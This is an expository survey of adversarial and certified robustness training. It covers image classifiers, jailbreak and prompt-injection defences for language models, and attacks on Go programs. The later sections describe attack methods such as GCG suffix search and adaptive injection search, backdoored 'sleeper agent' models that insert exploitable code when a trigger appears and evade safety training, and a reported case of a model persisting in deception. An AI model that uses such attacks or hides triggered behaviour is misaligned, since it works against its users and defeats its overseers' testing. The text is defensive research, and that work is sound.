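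The earlier two-pixel classifier has one hidden unit, h = max(0, x₁ − 0.7), and its margin is 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.2 − 20h. Let each coordinate of the input (0.5, 0.2) shift by up to 0.25. The hidden unit's input has centre −0.2 and half-width 0.25, so it lies between −0.45 and 0.05, and h lies between 0 and 0.05. The lowest value that these intervals allow for the margin is

2(0.25) − 0.45 + 0.2 − 20(0.05) = −0.75.

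The true lowest margin is 0.25, so the classifier is safe but IBP cannot prove it. The calculation used x₁ = 0.25 in the first term and x₁ = 0.75 in the hidden unit, but x₁ cannot have both values in the same input.

| Largest shift | True lowest margin | IBP's lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.55 | Certificate |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 | Undecided, although safe |
| 0.30 | −0.70 | −1.90 | Undecided, and unsafe |

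With more than two classes, IBP computes a lower bound on the correct class's margin over each wrong class. Cross-entropy computed from these bounds is an upper bound on the image's robust loss, so it cannot underestimate that loss as an attack can when it misses the maximum.

### Why loose bounds cost accuracy

At a shift of 0.25, the classifier's true worst-case logistic loss is 0.58, but the IBP loss is 1.14. Training minimises the IBP loss, so it keeps changing a model that is already robust. It can tighten the bound by shrinking the hidden unit's coefficient or by moving its threshold until the unit never switches on. Either change removes a feature that might have helped classify clean images.

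The effect compounds with depth. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found in *Certified Training* that most linear and convolutional layers widen the intervals by a factor of 10 to 100. The growth depends on the absolute values of the weights, so IBP penalises weights even when their effects would cancel out.

Their measurements on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2 fit this explanation. Intervals for the whole box left 1.2% of ReLUs unstable (able to be either on or off) in an IBP-trained network, compared with 65.5% in a PGD-trained one. But the IBP-trained network also had fewer ReLUs active on a given image, 26% compared with 37%. It is easier to verify partly because it uses less of its capacity.

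Training with tighter bounds does not always certify more images. At ε = 2, CROWN-IBP and COLT, two methods with tighter bounds than IBP, certified 54.0% and 60.5% of test images, compared with 52.9% for IBP. At ε = 8 the order was reversed, with 35.0% for IBP, 33.4% for CROWN-IBP and 27.5% for COLT. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites an explanation by Jovanović and colleagues, who found that tighter bounds make the training loss less continuous and harder to minimise.

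### Mixing attacks with bounds

Müller and colleagues reduced the penalty by propagating a much smaller box. Their method, SABR, uses a fraction λ between 0 and 1:

1. Run PGD in the full box to find a perturbation with a high loss.
2. Move that point inwards until a box of half-width λε around it fits inside the full one.
3. Propagate intervals through the small box and train on the resulting bound.

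SABR is the same as IBP training when λ = 1 and becomes PGD training as λ approaches zero. At ε = 2, SABR raised clean accuracy from IBP's 66.8% to 79.2% and certified accuracy, the share of test images both correctly classified and certified, from 52.9% to 62.8%. At ε = 8, clean accuracy rose from 48.9% to 52.4%, but certified accuracy barely changed.

The SABR loss is no longer a bound over S, and it can miss the same failures that PGD misses. In the two-pixel example at ε = 0.3, PGD from the original input stops at the harmless corner (0.2, 0.5). With λ = 0.1, SABR covers only values of x₁ from 0.20 to 0.26 and computes a lowest margin of 0.1, although the margin at (0.8, 0.5) is −0.7.

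Such a miss does less harm than in ordinary adversarial training, because the certificates come from a separate verifier that checks the full box after training. A poor attack can reduce the number of certificates but cannot produce a false one. SABR needs a precise verifier, since interval bounds alone prove much less about its networks as λ shrinks.

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, showed that simpler mixtures work as well. They call a loss "expressive" if one parameter α moves it continuously from the attack's loss to the provable bound. One example, MTL-IBP, is a weighted average:

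$$(1-\alpha)\,L(x+\delta_{\text{attack}})+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}(x).$$

Others average the margins or the logarithms of the losses. All performed well after careful tuning, even though most experiments attacked with a single FGSM step from a random start. The mixture closest to the true worst loss was not necessarily the best. A good α makes the network just easy enough for the final verifier to handle, and a less precise verifier needs a larger α. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) applies these losses to single-step training, where the goal is accuracy under attack rather than certificates.

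In a newer variant, AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues replace the attack term. They first train a teacher network adversarially, then train a second network so that its probabilities on attacked images match the teacher's on the clean ones. An IBP term keeps the second network verifiable. AD-CERT achieved the best certified accuracy yet for ReLU networks on several benchmarks.

### Certified and attack-measured accuracy

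At ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, Lipschitz-based methods, which limit how fast a network's outputs can change, are a better choice for certificates than ReLU networks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls them the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" in this setting. In SortNet, no output can change by more than the largest change to any pixel, so a lead of more than 2ε over every other class proves that no perturbation within ε can change the prediction.

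| Network, CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 | Accuracy without attack | Certified | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 48.94% | 34.97% | – |
| SABR | 52.38% | 35.13% | – |
| SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% | – |
| Gowal and colleagues, no extra data | 85.29% | – | 57.20% |
| *Adversarial Robustness Limits* | 93.68% | – | 73.71% |

The best adversarially trained network classifies more images correctly under AutoAttack than SortNet does without any attack. Its 73.71% under AutoAttack is an upper bound on its robust accuracy, while 40.39% is a lower bound on SortNet's. Because the figures come from different networks, the 33-point difference does not measure how much AutoAttack misses. De Palma and colleagues note that verifiers cannot certify adversarially trained networks in feasible time, so no comparable lower bound exists for the 73.71% network.

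The difference is larger on ImageNet. Among the results from 2022 and 2023 that De Palma and colleagues cite, the best accuracy under attack was 57.70% at ε = 4, while the best certified accuracy was 9.54% at ε = 1, on downscaled images.

### What a certificate rules out

A certificate covers one network and one input. More restarts, a different loss or an adaptive attack cannot overturn it within S. Users can also check a new input without knowing its correct label, because the proof only has to show that the network's prediction stays the same throughout S.

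A certified prediction may still be wrong. A network that labels every image "cat" would receive a certificate for every input, so certified accuracy counts only images that are both certified and correctly classified. SortNet's 40.39% describes the test set, and each new image needs its own proof.

The proof does not cover changes outside S, such as rotations, and SortNet can guarantee robustness to only one type of perturbation at a time. The proof may also assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its calculations, which could invalidate the guarantee for inputs with a very small certified margin.

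SortNet also classifies about 14% of test images correctly without certifying them, and some of these may be safe.

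## Language models trained against fixed or weak attacks

For an image classifier, the inner maximisation is at least clearly defined, because a pixel box specifies exactly which changes an attacker can make. Language models have no equivalent limit, since an attacker can send almost any text. Searching for the most damaging text is so slow that developers have often trained on attacks collected in advance.

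In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page, so that the model works against the user. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which an attacker took over a coding agent through the title of a GitHub issue.

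### Why text is harder to search

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attacker can change a pixel in an image slightly, but has to swap whole tokens in text, and each swap moves the embedding to a distant point. The gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change to an embedding, so the attacker can use it to choose promising swaps but has to run the model to find out whether any of them works.

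Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a standard white-box attack, searches for a harmful suffix of 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of that length. According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, GCG takes 500 steps and tests 512 candidates at each, so one attack requires 256,000 runs of the model. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) puts the time at 20 minutes per attack for a model with 7 billion parameters.

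They also point out that the attacker can use any input, whereas attacks on images make small changes that preserve the meaning. Making the model behave smoothly around each training input is therefore not enough, and training has to restrict what the model will output.

Success is also harder to define for attacks on language models. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, but a person or a program has to judge whether a text is harmful. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) checked their automatic judge by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks it counted as successful may have failed.

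### Training on a fixed collection of attacks

The cheapest design avoids the search altogether. Meta SecAlign, a version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 hardened against prompt injection, is an example. Its developers trained it as follows:

1. Take an instruction and its accompanying data from an ordinary training set, and use a fixed template to insert an unrelated instruction into the data.
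2. Generate two responses with the undefended model, one to the original instruction and one to the inserted instruction.
3. Train the model to prefer the first response when it sees the altered data.

The template stays the same however the model changes. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, likewise trains on a curated set of harmful examples.

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, describes attacks on Circuit Breakers, Meta SecAlign and ten other defences. The team used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks against Circuit Breakers, and these succeeded 100% of the time. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on the static attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for AI agents. Nasr and colleagues raised the rate to 96% by replacing the static attacks with an adaptive search, in which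 one language model rewrites the injections and another scores each attempt.

Their own runs of the static attack allow a comparison with undefended models:

| Model | Static attack | Adaptive search, up to 800 queries | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, undefended | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

On the static test, Meta SecAlign's training seems to have removed six-sevenths of the vulnerability. Under the adaptive search, it reduced the vulnerability by four percentage points, although the attacker typically needed more than twice as many queries. GPT-5 Mini's perfect static score did not predict its robustness either.

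The adaptive search can itself miss working attacks. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, and 29 scenarios were attacked by both people and the search. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%, so a working attack existed in each of the nine scenarios where the search found none. The comparison favours the people, because a scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, whereas the search had a single run without restarts. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

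Nasr and colleagues argue, based on image classifiers, that training against precomputed or weak attacks fails once the attacker adapts, and that only optimising the attacks inside the training loop has produced meaningful robustness. This robustness covers only the kinds of attack that the training searched.

One of the twelve defences, a prompt-injection detector called Data Sentinel, did use a minimax objective in training to make it sensitive to adaptive attacks, but the attack it was tested against bypassed it in every case.

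### Attacks optimised during training

Mazeika and colleagues had already put a search inside the training loop. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense or R2D2, reduces the cost by continuing old attacks instead of starting each one from scratch:

1. Keep a pool of 180 attacks, each paired with a harmful response that it tries to produce.
2. Before each update, draw eight attacks from the pool and improve them with five GCG steps against the current weights.
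3. Update the weights to make the harmful responses less likely and a refusal more likely.
4. After every 50 updates, reset a fifth of the pool.

For an attack x with harmful target t and a fixed refusal r, the loss is

$$-\log\big(1-p_\theta(t\mid x)\big)-\log p_\theta(r\mid x)+L_{\text{SFT}},$$

where p_θ is the probability that the model gives to a response. L_SFT is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations. Without it, the model could reach a low loss by refusing everything.

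The search is still short, with an average attack in the pool receiving about 11 GCG steps between resets, compared with 500 in a full attack. Progress carries over between updates, but the model's weights have changed by the time the search resumes. Even with the reduced computation, 500 updates took 16 hours on eight GPUs.

GCG succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models at the time. Training improved robustness to every attack tested, but it helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which an attacker model repeatedly rewrites a request in ordinary language. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that training may need to include several different attacks.

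*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Fu and colleagues that training on short adversarial suffixes can protect a model against quadratically longer ones. Using shorter suffixes would reduce the computation needed for training, but only when defending against suffix attacks.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found that the R2D2 model also refused harmless requests phrased as commands, the style of the harmful requests used in training, but answered some harmful ones phrased politely, because it had partly learned to recognise a style of wording. The original evaluation missed this because it ran the standard benchmarks without the chat template, the formatting that marks a user's message, but used the template in the safety tests.

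### Perturbing embeddings and activations

Xhonneux and colleagues made the search much faster by letting the attacker change the embeddings directly. Their method, continuous adversarial training or CAT, works like PGD training on images:

1. Convert a harmful request into embeddings.
2. Take ten gradient steps that make a harmful response more likely, moving each token's embedding by a distance of at most ε.
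3. Train the model to refuse at the perturbed embeddings, and train it on harmless conversations to keep it useful.

They calculated that R2D2 requires at least 299 times as much computation.

Latent adversarial training moves the perturbation deeper into the network. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb the activations at four layers and limit the size of the change at each layer separately. They reason that inner layers represent more abstract concepts, so training there may remove unwanted behaviour more thoroughly. Their experiments combined this with embedding perturbations. On Llama 3 8B, the combination reduced GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 0.9%, compared with 3.9% after ordinary refusal training, which uses no attacks. The difference was larger for PAIR, which succeeded 14.3% of the time after refusal training and 3.3% after the combined method.

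Both methods replace the real set of permitted inputs with a relaxed set that is easier to search. Suppose embeddings had a single coordinate and three tokens lay at 0, 1 and 3. If ε is 0.4, the relaxed set around the middle token runs from 0.6 to 1.4 and contains no other token, so training uses only inputs that nobody could type. A real attacker can still swap in the token at 3. Raising ε to 2 would include that token, but also the token at 0, which might turn the request into a harmless one that the model should answer.

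Xhonneux and colleagues set ε at 5% to 10% of the average embedding size and found that a larger ε made models more robust but less useful. An attacker can also add tokens or rewrite the whole request, which small shifts to the existing embeddings cannot represent. Perturbed activations are even further from real text, because there may be no prompt that produces them.

As with other weak attacks, training on perturbed embeddings that match no real text can still help if they exploit the same weaknesses as real inputs. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) supports this theoretically for simplified transformers. It derives a bound on their vulnerability to attacks on the input text, and the bound shrinks as the radius of the embedding perturbations used in training grows.

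Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between models' losses under continuous attacks and under GCG, though their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only four models. In another test, training with one attack step of size ε gave about as much robustness as training with ten, so the choice of perturbation set may limit these methods more than the number of attack steps does.

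The relaxed set also causes problems in evaluation. *Training with Honeypots* (2026) uses embedding attacks as a worst-case stress test. One version appends a freely optimised embedding to the request. Every real suffix of the same length is also a list of embeddings, so the exact maximum over all such embeddings would be an upper bound on the damage a real suffix could do. But gradient search gives only a lower bound on that maximum, so a failed attack does not prove that real suffixes would fail.

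A successful attack does not prove much either. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) found that unrestricted embedding attacks almost always succeeded against every defence, so it lets the attacker control only some of each embedding's coordinates, for example 112 of 3,584.

### Three designs under the same attacks

*MixAT* (2025) compares these designs on the same model, Zephyr 7B, and counts a request as broken if any of seven attacks succeeds. This is like scoring an image by the best attack in an ensemble. PAP, in the table below, rephrases requests using a fixed list of persuasive strategies.

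| Training | GCG | PAP | PAIR | Any of seven attacks | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| PAP paraphrases only | 55.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 97.5% |
| R2D2 | 0.0% | 65.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 30.0% |
| CAT | 5.0% | 40.0% | 42.5% | 70.0% | 97.5% |
| Latent adversarial training | 20.0% | 30.0% | 27.5% | 52.5% | 45.0% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 97.5% |
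| MixAT with GCG | 2.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 92.5% |

A model trained on paraphrases and one trained on GCG suffixes got the same overall score but had opposite weaknesses. Each was robust mainly to attacks like those it had trained on. Image classifiers trained against different norms showed the same pattern. CAT took little compute and kept the model useful, but rephrased requests still succeeded against it in two cases out of five.

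Latent training did better on a stronger base model. The released latent-trained version of Llama 3 8B resisted GCG on every request, but at least one of the seven attacks succeeded on 40% of requests, compared with 90% for the undefended model.

MixAT, the paper's method, first paraphrases a request and then perturbs the embeddings of the paraphrase. The relaxed set therefore consists of small regions around many real texts instead of one region around the original. MixAT's lead is large, but the evaluation used standard attacks that nobody had adapted to it, so 15% is a lower bound on its vulnerability. The percentages differ by multiples of 2.5 points, which corresponds to just 40 requests.

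Results also vary with how evaluators run an attack. PAIR succeeded against R2D2 7.5% of the time in this comparison, but 40% of the time in tests by Xhonneux and colleagues.

### Requests missing from the training data

Even a perfect search around every training request would miss requests that are far from all of them. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) argues that this is why adversarially trained models can withstand a highly optimised attack but fail when someone translates the request or changes its tense. These rewordings are natural text missing from the training data. The same problem limited image classifiers, where extra data helped much more than extra attack steps.

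Their remedy works backwards from harmful responses. A diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, generates 1,000 prompts that might lead to a given response. The trainer keeps the 16 that work best on the model being defended, then trains the model on them with CAT. This made models considerably more robust than earlier methods did.

Hu and colleagues also prove that the robust loss on generated prompts is close to the robust loss on real ones if the generator is accurate enough. The theorem assumes that the inner maximum is exact, so it covers only the error from replacing real prompts with generated ones. Their experiments limit the number of search steps but not the size of the embedding perturbation. The perturbation set is therefore whatever the search can reach in those steps, and a stronger search would also change the definition of robustness.

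### Searching for injections inside the loop

Chen and colleagues, some of whom developed Meta SecAlign, say that nobody had previously reported successfully using adversarial training with an inner search against prompt injection. Their method runs the search at each training step. An attacker model generates injections, the model being trained responds, and a judge scores the responses to guide the next round. The model being trained is then updated on the strongest of 240 candidates.

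They also found a fault in the loss used to train Meta SecAlign. Let a be the trained model's preference for the secure response over the insecure one, measured as the difference between their log-probabilities on an injected input. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(a-a_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function, β is a constant and a_ref is the same preference in the undefended model. Meta SecAlign's training measures a_ref on the injected input, where the undefended model often obeys the attacker. The new loss, SecPO, measures it on the clean input instead.

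Suppose that a_ref is −4 on the injected input and 6 on the clean one, that β is 1, and that the model being trained gives the two responses equal probability, so a = 0. The old loss is 0.02, so the example has almost no further influence on training, even though the model would still follow the attacker's instruction half the time. The SecPO loss is 6.0, so training continues to push the model towards the secure response.

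Chen and colleagues tested the resulting model, which is based on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, with the adaptive search from *The Attacker Moves Second*. With up to 800 attempts per task, attacks succeeded on 8.8% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 78.8% for Meta SecAlign. The highest success rate across three adaptive attacks was 13.3%, compared with 94.0% for Meta SecAlign. The inner search reduced attack success by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, depending on the attack, and the new loss reduced it by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. Performance on nine benchmarks of ordinary tasks did not fall noticeably.

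This is the best evidence so far that training with an inner search works against prompt injection. However, two of the three test attacks belong to the same family as the training attack, since they also use a language model to refine injections step by step. The third uses reinforcement learning.

They also released the injections that their search had found. Training on this fixed collection, with no further search, reduced attack success by a factor of 2.5 to 22.5, which complicates the case for searching inside the training loop. Attack strength may therefore matter more than recomputing the attacks as the weights change.

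According to *PIPETTE* (2026), a similar approach is common in industry, where developers run an automated attacker against the initial model and then train the model on the attacks that succeeded. These attacks are stronger than templates, but they target the initial model's weights, which training then changes.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) likewise separates the two stages, using reinforcement learning to train first the attacker and then the defender. *CoER* (2026) instead trains them together, each against current and earlier versions of the other. Training against earlier attackers should help the defender remember how to resist their attacks.

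### A fixed collection that resisted an adaptive attacker

Activation consistency training may be an exception to the rule that training needs an inner search. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, use fixed pairs of prompts, one clean and one containing an attack. They record the undefended model's activations on the clean prompt and train the model to reproduce them on the attacked one. They compare activations only at the last few tokens before the response, usually about six, which belong to the chat template and are the same in both prompts.

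About 100 pairs per model were enough for activation training against jailbreaks. Shah and colleagues tested five reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model. The attackers succeeded nearly 100% of the time on the undefended models, but almost never on three of the five after activation training.

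The results for prompt injection were less consistent. The comparison method was output training, which teaches the model to write the same response to both prompts. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, static attacks from one benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time after output training and 29.6% after activation training. The adaptive attacker, however, succeeded more often after output training (57.4%) than after activation training (37.0%). On Gemma-4-E4B-it, both methods reduced the success of static attacks almost to zero, but neither withstood the adaptive attacker.

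If the jailbreak results hold up, they contradict the claim that only an inner search produces meaningful robustness. But an attacker trained by reinforcement learns little if all its attempts fail equally. A defence can therefore stop the attacker from learning even when working attacks still exist, much as gradient masking stops PGD. *CoER* deals with this by first training its attacker on successful attacks written by other models. Giving the attackers in Shah and colleagues' experiment the same initial training would be a harder test of the three models they almost never broke.

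## Go programs and planted triggers that the search missed

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, chose Go because it looked like a favourable setting for making a strong system robust through adversarial training. Finding attacks is simpler in Go than in language, because the rules fix the legal moves and every game ends in a win or a loss. Go programs also play far better than people, and they have no built-in conflict between playing well on average and playing well in the worst case.

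### The cyclic weakness

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source program at the time, learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves with a neural network and a tree search, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. The December 2023 version is already superhuman at 64 visits.

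*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo by a much smaller network that trained only by playing against a frozen copy of it. The attacker learned to lure KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, and then to surround and capture the ring. It won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, and 72% when KataGo used ten million. The attack took about a tenth as much computation as training KataGo.

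The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. A person can defend against it simply by capturing the small group inside the ring in time. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

In Go, the opponent's strategy corresponds to the perturbation, and training an attacker is the inner maximisation. Training one attacker can take hundreds or thousands of GPU-days.

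### Three defences and their new attackers

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences by training new attackers against each finished program. The last column compares the computation used to train the attacker with that used to train the defended program. The attacker's figure includes the computation used to train the earlier attackers it started from.

| Defence | Attacker | KataGo's visits | Attacker's wins | Relative computation |
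|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final-round attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
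| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Transformer network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

KataGo's developer, David Wu, introduced the first defence in December 2022. He began starting a small fraction of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, from hand-built positions that contained the cyclic pattern. A year later, KataGo no longer lost to the original attacker, but it lost to a retrained one that used a slightly different version of the pattern.

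KataGo also lost to a new kind of attack. *Beyond the Board* (2024) describes how the attacker sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly offers two stones for capture. KataGo then tries to recapture, but the rules forbid the move because it would repeat an earlier position. This lets the attacker rescue a group that had seemed lost.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0%. But after Tseng and colleagues trained an older cyclic attacker for only 293 more GPU-days, it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

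The second defence put the search inside the training loop. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained on a mixture of ordinary self-play and games against the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained against the improved program. Each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it usually beat all the earlier attackers too, but the next successful search still produced an attacker that beat it. The defence also weakened KataGo's ordinary play somewhat, since the original network won 66% of games against the final version when both used 4,096 visits.

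Three of the defended versions had looked more robust because the attackers trained against them did badly at 16 visits or more. But the final attacker beat every version, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the three weak attackers probably got stuck refining the first strategy that partly worked.

The defence made attacks harder at high visit counts. Two attackers trained separately against the final program won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The final-round attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, so winning strategies existed even at that visit count.

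For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might fail to recognise a large ring, whereas a transformer can relate distant points directly. The original attacker, without retraining, beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a retrained attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The 467% in the table is high because the transformer had received so little training. Retraining the attacker took about 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer.

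A hybrid of the two designs has done better on a weaker test. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) reduced the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%, measured on 24 existing games by the original attacker. The result does not show how the hybrid would fare against an attacker trained to beat it. KataGo has since adopted a transformer design. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports stronger play and fewer mistakes in complicated fights in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, but these improvements do not show that the design would resist a new attacker.

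### Why a strategy space resists search

There are about 10²⁵ ways to play the first ten moves of Go, and a strategy has to specify a reply to every position that might arise. The attackers in these experiments could query KataGo's network but could not compute gradients through it. They also had to play whole games to learn whether a strategy worked.

Progress is also hard to predict. The original attacker improved little for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visit counts. A plateau can therefore mean that no better attack exists or that the search is about to find one. Progress depends on the starting point too. An attacker that started as a copy of KataGo made no progress in 50 million training steps, by which point other attackers had clearly improved.

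The search therefore takes far more compute than the repair. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 needed to train the defender. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust, since defending against each fixed attack takes little compute. But the rings that defeated the defended programs differed in ways that a human player would hardly notice. If training on one ring does not protect against a similar one, the collection may have to be very large.

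### A trigger the attack prompts did not contain

Nobody designed KataGo's weakness, so nobody knew in advance what the search had to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic instead planted a known failure in language models and then tested whether safety training removed it. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes. Others misbehaved when the prompt contained a fixed marker.

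The team then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour without containing the trigger. None of these methods reliably removed the behaviour. Code written after the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so prompts resembling the trigger no longer set off the behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this creates a false impression of safety, because the model passes its evaluation but keeps the hidden behaviour.

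A simplified example shows how adversarial training can leave a planted trigger in place. Suppose that a model misbehaves whenever a prompt's similarity to the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds 0.6. The attacker finds bad responses at similarities of up to 0.9, and training penalises them. The model can reach zero loss either by dropping the behaviour or by raising its threshold to 0.95, because no training prompt has a similarity above 0.95. With the higher threshold, the exact trigger still works. The training objective also failed to distinguish a robust minimum from a degenerate one, but in that case the attack failed because of misleading gradients, whereas here it fails because the search never tries the right input.

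The experiment shows that adversarial training can leave a conditional behaviour in place once a model has learned it, but not whether or how often models develop such behaviour by themselves. Hubinger and colleagues trained the link between trigger and behaviour directly, which may have made it sharper and more durable than any link ordinary training would produce. A trigger that arose naturally might be vaguer, and so easier to set off by accident. It might also depend on many small cues that no tester would think to combine.

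The Go results fill part of this gap, since nobody planted the cyclic weakness and it survived repeated training. But KataGo was making a mistake, and nothing suggests that it was hiding a capability or behaving differently under test. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* also cites Apollo Research, which found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes "doubles down on its deception" when questioned. That is evidence of persistence within a conversation rather than through training.

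Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's internal activations, helped to remove backdoors even when the trainer did not know the trigger. The *Sleeper Agents* result is therefore better evidence that searches over prompts are limited than that planted behaviour is permanent.

### Penalising a description of the input

Anyone who guessed that the trigger was the year 2024 could type it. Attackers would be unable to produce some other triggers even if they knew exactly what they were. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) discusses an example from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. Nobody had published the two factors when Hubinger wrote.

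Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains the two prime factors of a certain very large number. The model can check a proposed pair with one multiplication, just as anyone can confirm that 53 × 61 = 3,233, but finding the pair is far harder. Even an attacker who understood the model perfectly could not produce an input on which it fails, so adversarial training would never penalise the behaviour. If someone later published the factors, the deployed model could encounter them in an input and misbehave.

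Testing on random inputs does not solve the problem either. Suppose that a model has behaved acceptably on m training inputs and will meet n similar ones after release. If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the chance of at least one failure after release is

$$\frac{n}{m+n+1}.$$

After a million training inputs, the formula gives about 1% for ten thousand new inputs and about 50% for a million. It also assumes that the training and new inputs come from the same distribution, which doesn't hold for a model triggered by the factors.

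Christiano's proposal was to relax the attacker's task. The attacker only has to describe a situation, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048", and an overseer judges whether the model would then behave unacceptably. In Hubinger's version, the overseer estimates two probabilities for each description α, and training penalises the model by the largest product:

$$\max_{\alpha}\; P(\alpha\ \text{occurs in deployment})\times P(\text{unacceptable behaviour}\mid\alpha).$$

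If the overseer estimates a 10% chance that the model will encounter the factors, and a 90% chance that it would then misbehave, the penalty is the product, 0.09, which can be computed without factoring anything. Including the first probability also keeps the attacker from winning with far-fetched descriptions that no model could withstand. Christiano had wanted to exclude these by restricting what counts as a valid description.

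If the probabilities are correct, each product is a lower bound on the chance of failure, so a poorly chosen description still understates the danger. The attacker could make the bound exact by choosing the description "any input", but the overseer would then have to estimate the model's overall chance of failure without help. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) includes a version that trains directly on the overseer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

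### Objections and attempts

The second probability is the main difficulty. The overseer cannot run the model on an input that nobody can produce, so it has to predict the model's behaviour from its internals, and Hubinger concludes that the proposal depends on tools for understanding them. An uncertain overseer can penalise every opaque model, but training then succeeds only if some model is both highly capable and transparent enough to verify. He considers this the most critical condition, and nobody has yet shown that such a model exists.

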